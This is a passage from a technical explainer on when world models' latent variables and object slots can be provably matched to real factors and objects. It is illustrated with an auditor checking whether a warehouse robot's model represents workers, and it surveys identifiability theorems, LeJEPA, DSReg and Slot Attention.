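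Labels solve this particular problem, because a probe trained on them would learn to compute (u + v)/√2, which is p. In terms of the five claims about having a concept, both models allow a simple readout, but only model A has a separate variable for the worker. If latents match the true state up to a linear map, linear probes work, and *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) argues that simple planning does too.

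The mixture does more harm when someone changes a single latent. Raising u in model B to simulate a worker stepping out would also brighten the aisle. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup without moving a knife. If one latent mixes their positions, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife. When the mixing is nonlinear, as in the four-step detour, even a linear probe may fail.

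### The experiment of 2018

Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods of the time in practice. All were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that encodes each image as a probability distribution over latents and decodes a sample from it. A VAE is trained with a penalty for latents that stray from independent Gaussians, and the variants differed mainly in an extra penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. The team trained each method on seven data sets of simple images with known factors, using six strengths of the extra penalty and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. Every model had ten latents and the same network design.

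They then used the known factors to score each model for disentanglement. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the team attributed the rest to the seed, which sets the random starting point of training. A model with poor settings and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with good settings and an unlucky seed.

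They also found no way to pick out the good models without labels, and reconstruction error and similar measures were little help. The settings that had scored best did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials when the data set and metric stayed the same. This fell to 59.3% when the data set was drawn at random, and to 54.9%, close to chance, when the metric was random too.

These were small models of still images, and the paper calls such data sets toy-like. The scatter between seeds is expected if many solutions fit equally well, but it could also arise if training sometimes gets stuck. Auditors still have reason for caution, because retraining the same code on the same footage may move "person" to a different latent or spread it over several.

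### What the theorem leaves open

Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility of disentanglement in practice. Their theorem allows any generating process, while real scenes have structure. A training method can exploit that structure through an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well. They argued that the bias must not only select a solution but select one that matches how the data arose. They also named time order, interaction and weak labels as promising ways around the problem, since the theorem is about unlabelled frames in no particular order.

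Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced an unintended bias in VAEs to a simplification in the encoder, which gives each latent its own amount of noise. This pushes the decoder towards local orthogonality, so that small changes to two different latents alter the image in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses its axes in a similar way, by finding perpendicular directions of greatest variation. *Disentangling Disentanglement* (2024) presents a proof that, for linear decoders, this simplification leaves only solutions whose latents match independent factors of variation, and argues that the reasoning extends to nonlinear decoders.

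The symmetry between rotated solutions isn't perfect in real VAEs. But the six methods in the 2018 experiment all used this kind of encoder, and the random seed still had a large effect on the results. The preferred axes also may not match the auditor's concepts. PCA finds the directions of greatest variation, and across a million frames the lights vary far more than the presence of people.

Other replies restrict m itself. Horan, Richardson and Weiss, in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, proved that unlabelled data suffice if the factors are not Gaussian and m is a local isometry, meaning that a small step in the factors produces an equally large step in the image. Buchholz and colleagues relaxed this to conformal maps, which preserve angles but let the scale vary from place to place. They showed that if there are at least three factors and at most one is Gaussian, the factors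 can be identified up to order, sign, a shift and a common scale. Gresele and colleagues proposed the looser condition that different factors change the image in perpendicular directions, and showed that it excludes many of the known counterexamples. Buchholz and colleagues could prove only local identifiability under that condition. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also relies on properties of the generating process, and its results hold for a wide range of factor distributions.

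The stricter conditions are a poor fit for a warehouse camera. One step by a worker near the lens changes far more pixels than the same step at the end of the aisle, so the mapping from the worker's position to the image cannot be an isometry when distances are measured in steps and pixels.

The rotation problem recurs in current joint-embedding models. LeJEPA, a recent example, pushes its latents towards independent standard Gaussians, whose joint distribution is unchanged by rotation. If the true factors are also standard Gaussians and all drift at the same rate, minimizing LeJEPA's training loss recovers them up to a rotation or reflection. Zheng and colleagues observe that no criterion based only on the distribution of the latents can reduce this ambiguity, and they look for the missing information in the images.

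Their method, DSReg, records which observed variables, such as pixels, each latent affects. If two factors affect different sets of pixels, then after a rotation mixes them, both latents affect every pixel in either set. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation that leaves the fewest links between latents and pixels. They prove that this recovers each factor up to order and sign, without labels or a decoder, as long as no two factors affect exactly the same pixels and their effects don't cancel by coincidence.

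Lighting and a worker's position would probably pass that test, because the lights also affect the ceiling. The positions of two workers who roam the same floor might fail it, because each worker can appear in every pixel where the other can. A latent could therefore still blend the two positions.

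## Data and assumptions under which latent variables can be recovered

Unordered frames alone do not determine what a model's latents stand for. Footage from a real warehouse also comes with timestamps, a log of the robot's commands, and perhaps a record of which shift was working. Causal representation learning studies how to recover causal variables and their relations from raw observations, and many of its theorems show how one additional kind of information like these restores identifiability. An auditor can use these theorems to decide what to request from the robot's makers.

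Most of these theorems assume that the observation determines the state, so two different states never look alike. This assumption fails when, for example, a shelf hides a worker from the camera. The guarantees therefore apply at best to what the camera shows or what the model can infer from its memory of earlier frames.

### An observed auxiliary variable

In the earlier example, p is the worker's reach into the path, l is the brightness of the aisle, and their mixtures are u = (p + l)/√2 and v = (p − l)/√2. If p and l are independent Gaussians with variance 1 during the day shift, the mixtures are too, so the frames contain no evidence for choosing p and l over u and v. At night, fewer people are about and the lighting varies more, so in this example p and l remain independent but the variance of p drops to 0.25 and that of l rises to 4. The covariance of u and v is half the difference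 between the variances of p and l, which is 0 by day and −1.875 at night. If every frame is labelled with its shift, and training requires latents that are independent within each shift, then p and l still qualify, while the correlation at night rules out u and v.

The shift serves here as an auxiliary variable, an extra observation k recorded with each frame. Khemakhem and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, extended the idea to nonlinear cameras. Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, state a version for scenes that change over time. Given the current state s and the auxiliary variable k, the next values of the factors must be independent of one another, and each must have a density of the form

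log p(sᵢ′ | s, k) = Σⱼ λᵢⱼ(s, k) qᵢⱼ(sᵢ′) − log Zᵢ(s, k).

The functions q are fixed, and for a Gaussian factor they are the value and its square. The weights λ depend on the context, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weights must vary across contexts in enough independent ways. Each learned latent is then an invertible function of one factor, but which factor it matches is unknown.

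The number of contexts needed depends on the method. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested one method that needs 2n + 1 contexts if n factors change between them, so ten changing factors would require 21 different shifts, sites or seasons. An auditor can count the contexts, check that the records are accurate, and use a few labelled frames to see whether p is distributed differently at night, but cannot directly test whether unmeasured factors are independent.

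### Timestamps and sparse mechanisms

If the statistics of the footage change over time, time can be the auxiliary variable. In time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016, a network learns to identify which segment of a recording a frame came from. Zheng and colleagues note that if the statistics stay constant, methods of this kind need the factors' changes from one frame to the next to be non-Gaussian in some way.

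Time order also makes the independence assumption easier to meet. With motion-sensor lighting, p and l are not independent within a frame. But if the lights respond one frame after somebody walks in, the next values of p and l can still be independent given the current state. At a low frame rate, both changes fall within the same frame and the assumption fails. An auditor can check this by comparing the sensor's delay with the time between frames.

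Another approach assumes that mechanisms are sparse, meaning that each factor's next value depends on only a few others. Suppose that the expected next value of p is 0.9p and that of l is 0.5l, which makes two links. For the mixtures, the same dynamics become

u′ = 0.7u + 0.2v  
v′ = 0.2u + 0.7v

on average, which makes four. A training penalty on the number of links would therefore favour p and l, leaving only their order and a separate distortion of each unknown. If both factors drifted at the same rate, the mixtures would have two links as well, and the penalty would not help. An auditor can ask people who know the warehouse whether its parts really do influence each other so little.

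Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* that a sparsity penalty can also divide the latents into a block relevant to a task and a block irrelevant to it, without interventions. For delivering pallets, the relevant block might hold shelves, forklifts and people together. Their definition links the state to a task through the agent's actions, so people count as relevant only if the recorded robot's actions depended on them.

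### Interventions

An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of leaving it to its usual causes. It is perfect if it removes all influence of those causes on the variable, as when an engineer overrides the motion sensors and switches the aisle lights at random. Brightness then carries no information about people, while everything else in the warehouse works as before.

If the auditor knows which variable the engineer changed, they can name the latent that responds after that variable. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) studied the harder case in which the data come from several interventions but nobody recorded their targets. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) summarizes the field and says that continuous latents can typically be recovered only up to reordering and a separate distortion of each one. Squires and colleagues (2023) studied a fully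 linear model with perfect interventions on single variables, and even there the order and scale of the latents stay unknown.

An unknown distortion of a latent matters when a concept depends on a threshold. The path counted as occupied when p exceeded 3.54, but if the latent is an unknown invertible function of p, we have to measure which value of the latent corresponds to that threshold. Zhang and colleagues avoid thresholds by using latents that take only a few values, such as 0 and 1. They prove that, for almost all parameter values, these latents can be recovered up to relabelling from ordinary observations, without interventions. Their proof requires the observed variables to be independent of one another given the latents. That may be reasonable for the answers to a school test, one of their applications, but raw camera frames don't satisfy it. If the only latent is whether the path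 is occupied, neighbouring pixels of the same jacket still vary together once its value is fixed.

The auditor needs evidence that an intervention changed only its target. For example, an engineer who walks into the aisle to flip the switch changes p as well as l, and a ceiling camera would show this.

### Labels and physical laws

Labels of the true state are the most direct way to recover latent variables, because they determine the variables' order, scale and names. They do this only for the labelled concepts, and only in scenes like the labelled ones.

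Engineers can also build physical knowledge into the latent. Suppose they require one latent, y, to be a smooth function φ of the height q of a falling box, and require its acceleration to be −9.8 metres per second squared. If the box moves at velocity w, the chain rule gives

y″ = φ″(q)w² − 9.8φ′(q).

This can equal −9.8 at every velocity only if φ″ = 0 and φ′ = 1. So y must be the height in metres plus an unknown constant, which the auditor can find by measuring one height. The auditor can check the law by timing dropped boxes. Workers' movements follow no law this simple, so physical knowledge helps more with pallets and the robot's own motion than with people.

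### When LeJEPA recovers the state

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 bring these ideas closer to the models an auditor will meet. LeJEPA, as already described, recovers Gaussian factors up to a rotation or reflection if they all drift at the same rate. It trains on pairs of related frames, such as two moments of a video, and pulls the two latents of each pair together. The Gaussian target keeps the encoder from giving every frame the same latent. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* models the drift as

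z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two moments.

The proof of recovery splits any candidate latent into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of its variance. The correlation between the latent's values at the two moments is then

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

For ρ = 0.9, a linear latent has a correlation of 0.9, a purely quadratic one 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.729. Any curvature therefore increases the distance between the two latents of a pair and raises the training loss. The paper also proves the converse that, among worlds with independent factors, unchanging statistics and additive noise, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which every optimal encoder is linear.

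Real training never reaches the exact optimum. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the latents are correctly scaled and uncorrelated, the mean squared error of the recovered state is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.018, the bound is 0.11. Like the error bound for natural latents, this bound barely constrains errors on rare events. An otherwise perfect encoder that set p to 0 whenever the path was occupied would have a mean squared error of about 0.003, far below the bound.

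In simulations with up to 2,048 factors, a linear readout of the latents explained more than 99.9% of the variance in the true factors. The image test used Reacher, a simulated arm whose state is the angles of its two joints. One encoder learned from pairs of images in which the angles followed the Gaussian drift, so the arm took a broad range of positions. A linear readout of that encoder's latents explained 95% of the variance in the angles when ρ was 0.99 and 67% when it was 0.30.

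A second encoder learned from 10,000 episodes in which a trained agent moved the arm towards goals. With pairs of adjacent frames, the readout explained 71% of the variance in the first angle and none in the second. With frames eight steps apart, it explained 80% and 78%. In the opposite direction, the true angles never explained more than half of the variance in the latents, so much of what the latents encoded was not a linear function of the angles. The goal-directed data violated several assumptions. The angles were not Gaussian, the two joints drifted at different rates, and the joints had limits. The experiment does not show which of these violations impaired recovery.

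Footage of a robot delivering pallets is goal-directed in the same way. The robot's makers could add footage of it wandering, as the paper recommends, but the staff's movements would still be goal-directed.

If the encoder has fewer latents than the world has factors, it keeps as many factors as it has room for and recovers the rest poorly, as a test with eight true factors showed. The paper does not establish which factors are kept, so the people could be among those recovered poorly. The paper's guarantee for planning also covers only costs that stay the same when the state is rotated, such as the distance to a goal. A penalty for entering an occupied path depends on p alone, so somebody has to find the direction of p among the latents before a planner can apply the penalty.

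### Two margins for models that take actions

LeJEPA's theorem does not cover how the world responds to the robot's actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* adds actions for linear systems with Gaussian noise, and its guarantee requires two conditions.

The condition for the state compares how predictable its different parts are. Let R be the covariance of Az + Ba, the part of the next state that is predictable from the present state and action. Since every factor has variance 1, the eigenvalues λ of R are the predictable shares of variance in different directions. The representation margin is

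γ = λ_min − λ_max²,

and it must be positive. Suppose that 95% of the variance in the lighting is predictable and 60% of that in a worker's position. The margin is 0.60 − 0.95² = −0.30. A curved function of the lighting, such as its square, would be easier to predict than the worker, so the theorem no longer excludes latents that represent the lighting in more than one way at the worker's expense. With shares of 0.90 and 0.85, the margin would be 0.04. The least predictable factor sets the margin, and in a warehouse that is quite likely to be a person. A negative margin doesn't prove that recovery fails, though: in the paper's experiments the error changed smoothly as the margin passed through zero.

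The transition margin is the smallest variance that remains in any direction of the action once the state is known. If the robot always brakes for people and never brakes otherwise, this margin is zero, and the data cannot separate the effect of braking from the effect of having a person ahead. Two models could then make the same predictions on all the recorded footage but different predictions about what would happen if the robot did not brake for a person.

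A small positive margin is enough in principle, but it still allows large errors. The paper constructs a model whose error is δ on the recorded behaviour and δ divided by the margin on more varied actions. If the only variation comes from random noise with standard deviation 0.1, the margin is 0.01, so an error of 0.001 in training becomes 0.1 on more varied actions. Not every trained model will necessarily behave this way, but the experiments showed the same trend. Models trained without random variation predicted the recorded behaviour accurately but did badly on untried actions. Adding variation improved the predictions for untried actions and the plans that relied on them.

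The makers can estimate this margin from the command log and an independent record of the state. Raising it is harder, because the data would need cases where the robot fails to brake for people, and the makers would have to stage those with dummies.

Kori and Russo (2026) add in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that recorded actions reveal causal effects only if the actions were randomized or the modelled state includes everything that influenced both the action and its outcome. For example, if human drivers braked when they heard footsteps, before anyone came into view, a model trained without sound could learn that braking makes people appear.

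### From a mixture to single variables

DSReg searches for the rotation of a trained model's latents that gives the fewest links between latents and pixels. Zheng and colleagues freeze the encoder and transform its latents so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They pick some frames as anchors, find each anchor's nearest neighbours among the latents, and fit a linear regression that predicts the pixels from the latents in that neighbourhood. The regression coefficients estimate how strongly each latent affects each pixel. They then search for the rotation that minimizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is a proxy for the number of links.

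They scored the results by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true factor with one latent and averages the absolute correlations, so a perfect score is 1.

| Images | MCC before DSReg | MCC after DSReg |
|---|---|---|
| Eight coloured parts that change in brightness | 0.625 | 0.958 |
| Eight objects, each moving in its own lane | 0.591 | 0.961 |
| 3DShapes, rendered rooms with six factors | 0.640 | 0.921 |

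DSReg reached only about 0.60 on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes. A linear readout of all the latents together explained just 53% of the variance in the factors there, and rotating the latents cannot restore information that the encoder has lost.

The gain from DSReg is clearest when labels are scarce. One test used a handful of labelled examples to choose the single latent that best matched a factor and to set its scale. On the first two image sets, predictions from that latent were slightly worse than guessing the average before DSReg, but explained 88% and 90% of the variance afterwards.

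All of these images were simulated or rendered, and objects that keep to separate lanes affect different pixels by design, as the theorem requires. Size is another obstacle, because V-JEPA 2 produces 360,448 numbers per frame, whereas the largest run on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory had 8,192 latents. DSReg also needs more neighbours around each anchor than there are latents, and the recommended number is one and a half times as many. For V-JEPA 2 that would mean about 540,000 frames, over half of the warehouse footage, which is too large a share to all be close to the anchor. V-JEPA 2 also lacks the Gaussian objective that the guarantee depends on.

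### What happens when the assumptions fail

Chen and colleagues built CausalVerse to test such methods on more realistic images whose true variables are known. It has 24 simulated scenes of people in rooms, physical processes, robots and traffic. On three of the physical scenes, they ran four methods without ensuring that the methods' assumptions held. Sufficient Change, for example, had four contexts instead of the 2n + 1 it needs. They also trained one network directly on the true values. In the results, R² is the share of variance in the true variables that the latents jointly explain.

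| Method | What it relies on | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | True values as labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | Enough different contexts | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | Pairs of related images | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | Several views of one scene | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | Few links between variables | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the four unsupervised methods kept most of the information but left it mixed across the latents. This was expected for Contrastive Learning and Multiview, whose theorems guarantee recovery only of blocks of variables. Video was harder still, with five methods that use time order scoring between 0.17 and 0.25 in MCC on a scene of falling objects and a scene with a robot.

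Wrong context records harmed Sufficient Change more than missing ones. Its score fell somewhat when it was given a single context, but with false context labels its R² fell to −6.8, far worse than always predicting the mean. An auditor who relies on shift records should therefore check them first. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of one scene with enough contexts, Sufficient Change's MCC clearly improved, as its theorem predicts.

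Results are similar for pretrained video generators. Sandilya and colleagues froze a video diffusion model and trained only a small network on top of its latents, using time or other auxiliary information. On the same two CausalVerse video scenes and a simulated walking robot, the new latents explained nearly all of the variance in the true state, yet MCC was only 0.63 to 0.70. They note that their theorem covers individual variables only if its assumptions hold, and that otherwise each latent may mix several variables. They also ran iVAE, the method of Khemakhem and colleagues, which scored 0.68 on the robot scene, where Chen and colleagues had measured 0.19. Such a large gap between two runs of the same method suggests that the set-up matters about as much as the underlying theorem.

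### Recovered factors and human names

Even perfect recovery shows only that, for example, latent 17 is an invertible function of one real factor. It doesn't show that the factor is a person's distance from the robot. Kori and Russo note that the coordinates of a latent state need not have fixed names, and they separate what data can identify from what experts have to supply. Experts have to supply a factor's name unless the data include a label for it or an intervention known to target it.

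The true factor may also differ from the concept. It could, for instance, be the distance to the nearest moving thing of any kind. The auditor can find this out only by comparing latent 17 with labelled scenes that contain forklifts as well as workers.

| What to supply | What the theory recovers | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| An auxiliary variable with enough contexts, or timestamps on footage whose statistics drift | Each factor separately | Order, and a separate distortion of each factor |
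| Sparse links between factors over time | Each factor separately | Order, and a separate distortion of each factor |
| Interventions with unknown targets | Each causal variable | Order and distortion, or order and scale if everything is linear |
| An intervention with a known target | The variable that the experimenter changed | Its units and distortion |
| Observations that are independent given a few discrete latents | Each discrete latent | Which latent is which |
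| A physical law, such as free fall | The quantity in physical units | A constant offset |
| Pairs of frames from a broadly sampled Gaussian world (LeJEPA) | The whole state | A rotation or reflection |
| The same, with varied actions and both margins positive | The state and its response to actions | One shared rotation or reflection |
| LeJEPA's conditions, with factors that affect different sets of pixels (DSReg) | Each factor separately | Order and sign |
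| Labels of the concept | The labelled concept, with its name | Behaviour in scenes unlike the labelled ones |

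## Object slots as the units to audit

Most of the theorems so far are about recovering single variables, such as one worker's distance from the robot, but safety requirements are mostly about whole objects. A slot is a block of latents meant to describe one object in the scene. If the warehouse model represented the worker in one slot and the forklift in another, an auditor could compare each slot with one real object. Having a separate slot for each object corresponds to Claim 3 of the five claims about having a concept, which is that the concept has its own variable or slot.

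Slots also give the auditor far fewer numbers to examine. V-JEPA 2 has no slots and spreads the direction of a movement across many patches, so a probe may have to use all 360,448 latents. *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 slots of 64 numbers each to describe a rendered scene, or 704 in all.

### Slot Attention

Most current slot models build on a mechanism that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced. An image encoder first turns the picture into a set of feature vectors, roughly one for each small patch. Slot Attention then sorts the patches into K slots:

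1. Draw K starting slots at random from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread come from training.
2. Score each patch i against each slot j. Learned linear maps turn the patch into a vector kᵢ and the slot into a vector qⱼ, both of length D, and the score is Mᵢⱼ = kᵢ·qⱼ/√D.
3. Divide each patch among the slots with a softmax, so that slot j gets the share Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ)/Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ).
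4. For each slot, average the patches in proportion to the shares it received: uⱼ = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼvᵢ / Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ, where vᵢ is a third linear map of the patch.
5. Compute the new slot from the old slot and uⱼ with a small recurrent network, which is the same for every slot.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until they have run three times.

The slots compete in step 3 because each patch's shares add up to 1. If a patch scores 2, 1 and 0 against three slots, the slots get 67%, 24% and 9% of it. The update then moves the first slot closer to that patch, so it usually gets an even larger share in the next round. In the pictures Locatello and colleagues examined, some slots still mixed parts of several objects after the first round, but by the second they had begun to specialize.

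Training needs no labels. A decoder draws each slot separately as a small picture with a mask and blends the pictures, and the model learns by reducing the difference between the result and the original image. On rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, the masks matched the true objects almost perfectly. But one of five training runs on a set of Tetris-like shapes cut the images into stripes, and a plain background usually ended up spread over all the slots.

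The slots start with random values and go through identical steps, so no slot is reserved for a particular object. The worker may be in slot 2 on one run and slot 3 on the next. But every slot uses the same format, so an auditor can train one probe to detect whether a slot describes a person and apply it to all of them.

### Slots in video and in world models

To follow objects through a video, a model needs each slot to stay with its object. The usual design alternates between two networks. A predictor P estimates the next slots from the last ones, and a corrector C runs Slot Attention on the new frame's features h, starting from that estimate:

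ŝₜ = P(sₜ₋₁)  
sₜ = C(hₜ, ŝₜ)

*From Vicious to Virtuous Cycles* (2026) traces this line of work from SAVi and STEVE to SlotContrast (2025). SAVi and STEVE passed slots from frame to frame, and SlotContrast also trains each slot to be more similar to itself in the previous frame than to any other slot.

The name "predictor" can mislead an auditor who is looking for knowledge of how people move. In *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed SlotContrast's predictor and copied the old slots forward instead. This worked at least as well as the predictor on YouTube-VIS, a collection of real videos. When they instead found the slots afresh in every frame, segmentation of single frames stayed as good as SlotContrast's, but the score over whole videos fell from 32.1 to 12.1 because the slots changed order at random. So a model can outline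 a worker well in every frame without keeping the worker in the same slot.

A slot world model adds the robot's action to the prediction. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, trained a transformer to predict future slots. Like V-JEPA 2, the model plans towards a picture of the goal, but its planner measures the distance slot by slot, with ẑₖ for the predicted slot:

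J = (1/K) Σₖ ‖ẑₖ − zₖ,goal‖².

This cost function makes sense only if slot k describes the same object in the prediction and in the goal. If an encoder doesn't keep its slots in the same order, the planner has to match predicted slots to goal slots again at every planning step.

### When slots provably match objects

Several theorems give conditions under which slots must match objects. These conditions restrict how a scene turns into an image but barely restrict the distribution of the factors, so they can hold even if workers and forklifts tend to appear together.

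In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) assume two properties. The first, compositionality, requires each pixel to depend on at most one object. An object's pixels may change from frame to frame, so two workers who roam the same floor can satisfy the condition as long as they don't overlap in the image.

The second property, irreducibility, requires that an object cannot be cut into two parts that share no information. Let J_S be the matrix of derivatives of the pixels in S with respect to the object's latents. For every division of the object's pixels into S₁ and S₂, the condition is

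rank J_{S₁∪S₂} < rank J_{S₁} + rank J_{S₂}.

Suppose a worker's only latents are two coordinates on the floor. Changing them moves the head and the legs together, so each part has rank 2, and the whole worker also has rank 2, less than the parts' sum of 4. A worker and a pallet that move separately have rank 4 together, which equals the sum of their ranks, so they don't count as one object.

If an encoder and decoder reconstruct every image perfectly, the decoder is compositional, and the model has exactly as many latents as the scene, the theorem guarantees that each learned slot is an invertible function of one object's latents. The proof works by counting latents. If one slot held all the information about pixels from two objects, the model would have too few latents left to reconstruct the rest of the scene. If the model moved some of that information to another slot, one of the pixels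 would depend on two slots, which a compositional decoder doesn't allow.

Real slot models usually have more latents than the scene needs. When Brady and colleagues tested three existing designs, the slots also held information about other objects, and the decoder presumably ignored that information. A probe that detects the worker may therefore be reading the pallet's slot, even though the pallet's mask looks perfect.

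In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) instead assume that the image is a sum of pictures, one for each object's block of latents z_B.

x = Σ_B f_B(z_B)

They prove that a model with a decoder of this form recovers each block, up to the order of the blocks and an invertible change within each one. The main assumptions, in plain words, are:

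- The model reconstructs the training images exactly.
- Each object's picture changes in a sufficiently nonlinear way as the object's latents change. If the pictures changed linearly, any invertible linear mixture of the latents would fit equally well.
- Every arrangement of objects in the training data can turn into every other one gradually, without leaving the arrangements that the data cover. Otherwise two blocks could swap objects between one group of arrangements and another.
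- Each object's picture determines that object's latents.

The same theorem covers some combinations that are missing from the training data. In one test, the training images never showed two balls in the upper half of the frame together, yet the additive decoder could draw them that way. This would help if the footage showed workers and forklifts at every spot in an aisle but never side by side. However, an audit relies on the encoder, and a decoder's ability to draw a new scene doesn't ensure that the encoder represents it correctly. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) proves that slots generalize to new combinations if the decoder has a suitable structure and training also enforces consistency between encoder and decoder.

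Ordinary warehouse scenes break these assumptions. When a steel door reflects a worker, the door's pixels depend on both. Floor pixels in a shadow also depend on whoever casts it. When a forklift partly hides a worker, pixels along the border depend on both, and the image isn't a sum of separate object images because the forklift hides part of the worker. Lachapelle and colleagues left overlapping balls out of their test images for this reason. Two workers in identical overalls cause a different problem, because swapping their latents leaves the image unchanged.

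The usual slot decoder isn't additive either, since its masks depend on all the slots. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) argues that such decoders still allow too little interaction between objects for real images. It proposes starting from a flexible transformer and penalizing interactions between slots. The theorems help explain why slots work on simple scenes, but an auditor cannot use them to certify a model trained on warehouse footage.

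### How well slots find objects now

Researchers usually score slots by comparing each slot's mask with the true object outlines. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures whether pixels of the same object end up in the same slot, with 0 for chance and 100 for a perfect match. Mean best overlap (mBO) finds the slot that best fits each object and averages the overlap, which is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover.

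*Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) reached an ARI of 86.6 and an mBO of 62.8 on YouTube-VIS, where the best earlier method in its comparison reached 46.8 and 41.5. Most earlier decoders had to reconstruct each object from its slot alone, so the slot had to record where the object was. The new decoder can also use the features of the current frame. It can follow an object with a slot computed from the first frame, and its mBO fell by 1.4% over 36 frames, compared with 14.7% and 19.5% for two older decoders.

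The method frees slots from recording location, which is a drawback for the warehouse because whether a worker is "in the robot's path" depends on location. An auditor would have to read the worker's position from the decoder's attention to the image instead of from the slot. Sabri and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can confuse objects that look identical, which might include two workers in the same uniform.

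Segmentation models have done much better than slots at outlining objects. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared slots with two segmentation models, Segment Anything (SAM) and High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES), on rendered still images. In scenes of 11 to 23 objects, the best slot method had a mean best overlap (mBO) of 29.9, compared with 63.8 for HQES and 69.7 for SAM, although only the slot method had been trained on images of that kind. They conclude that segmentation models have largely solved the separation of objects, but that choosing the relevant object among the many masks remains difficult.

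A segmentation model divides up the image but gives no information about a world model's latents. The auditor can compare the slots with its masks, which saves the work of outlining objects. Engineers can also build a world model on the segmented objects, as is done in some programs that write world models in code. The audit then has to cover the segmentation model too, because a worker missed in segmentation is absent from the world model's input.

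Better slots improve planning. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, Nazirjonov and colleagues kept the dynamics model and planner the same and varied only the quality of the slots. The success rate rose almost in step with the segmentation scores, then levelled off. The final model succeeded in 84.7% of trials, compared with 74.7% for an older encoder that broke objects up and mixed them with the background.

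The advantage over models without slots is less clear. When object colours changed, the slot model kept the highest success rate, but the success rate of DINO-WM, which plans over frozen image patches, fell only moderately. LeWM, which compresses the whole frame into one vector and learns its own features, did very badly. Most of the robustness therefore seems to come from the pretrained image features that the first two models share. All three failed when an object's shape changed. Slots do reduce the compute needed for planning by shrinking the latent, which *Slot-MPC* (2026) reports is 99% smaller than DINO-WM's.

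In a second task, a simulated arm moved a small cube. The large arm dominated the segmentation score, so the score was high even early in training and barely reflected how well the model segmented the cube. An auditor should therefore score people separately, because a person at the end of an aisle covers few pixels.

### Matching three slots to three objects

To compare slots with objects, the auditor must first find out which slot describes which object. Suppose a warehouse frame shows a worker covering 12 patches, a forklift covering 40 and a pallet covering 24. The model has three slots, and for simplicity the auditor ignores the floor and the shelves. The slots divide the patches as follows.

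| | Worker | Forklift | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 1 | 36 | 0 |
| Slot 2 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| Slot 3 | 11 | 2 | 2 |

Slot 3 covers 15 patches and the worker covers 12, with 11 in common. Together they cover 15 + 12 − 11 = 16 patches, so the overlap is 11/16, or 0.69. The same calculation gives every pair a score.

| | Worker | Forklift | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
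| Slot 2 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Slot 3 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

There are six ways to pair three slots with three objects. Matching slot 1 to the forklift, slot 2 to the pallet and slot 3 to the worker gives a total of 2.41, and no other pairing exceeds 0.93. With ten slots and ten objects there would be more than 3.6 million pairings, but the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

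Now the worker bends over the pallet. The forklift is split between slot 1, which covers its front 22 patches, and slot 2, which covers the back 18, while the worker and the pallet are merged in slot 3. The best pairing matches the forklift to slot 1 (overlap 0.55), the pallet to slot 3 (0.67) and the worker to slot 2 (0). The algorithm always returns a pairing, so an auditor who didn't look at the scores would train the probe for "worker" on the back of the forklift. Requiring a minimum overlap, such as 0.5, would mark the worker as unmatched.

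Both faults occur in practice. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) is about splitting in video, and describes an earlier method, SOLV, that merges slots to counter it. In the cube task of Nazirjonov and colleagues, the model merged the arm and its shadow into one slot. If a scene holds more objects than the model has slots, the model must either merge some objects or leave some out. For the robot, merging a worker with something else is more dangerous than splitting the worker across two slots, because two slots that both describe a person still raise the alarm.

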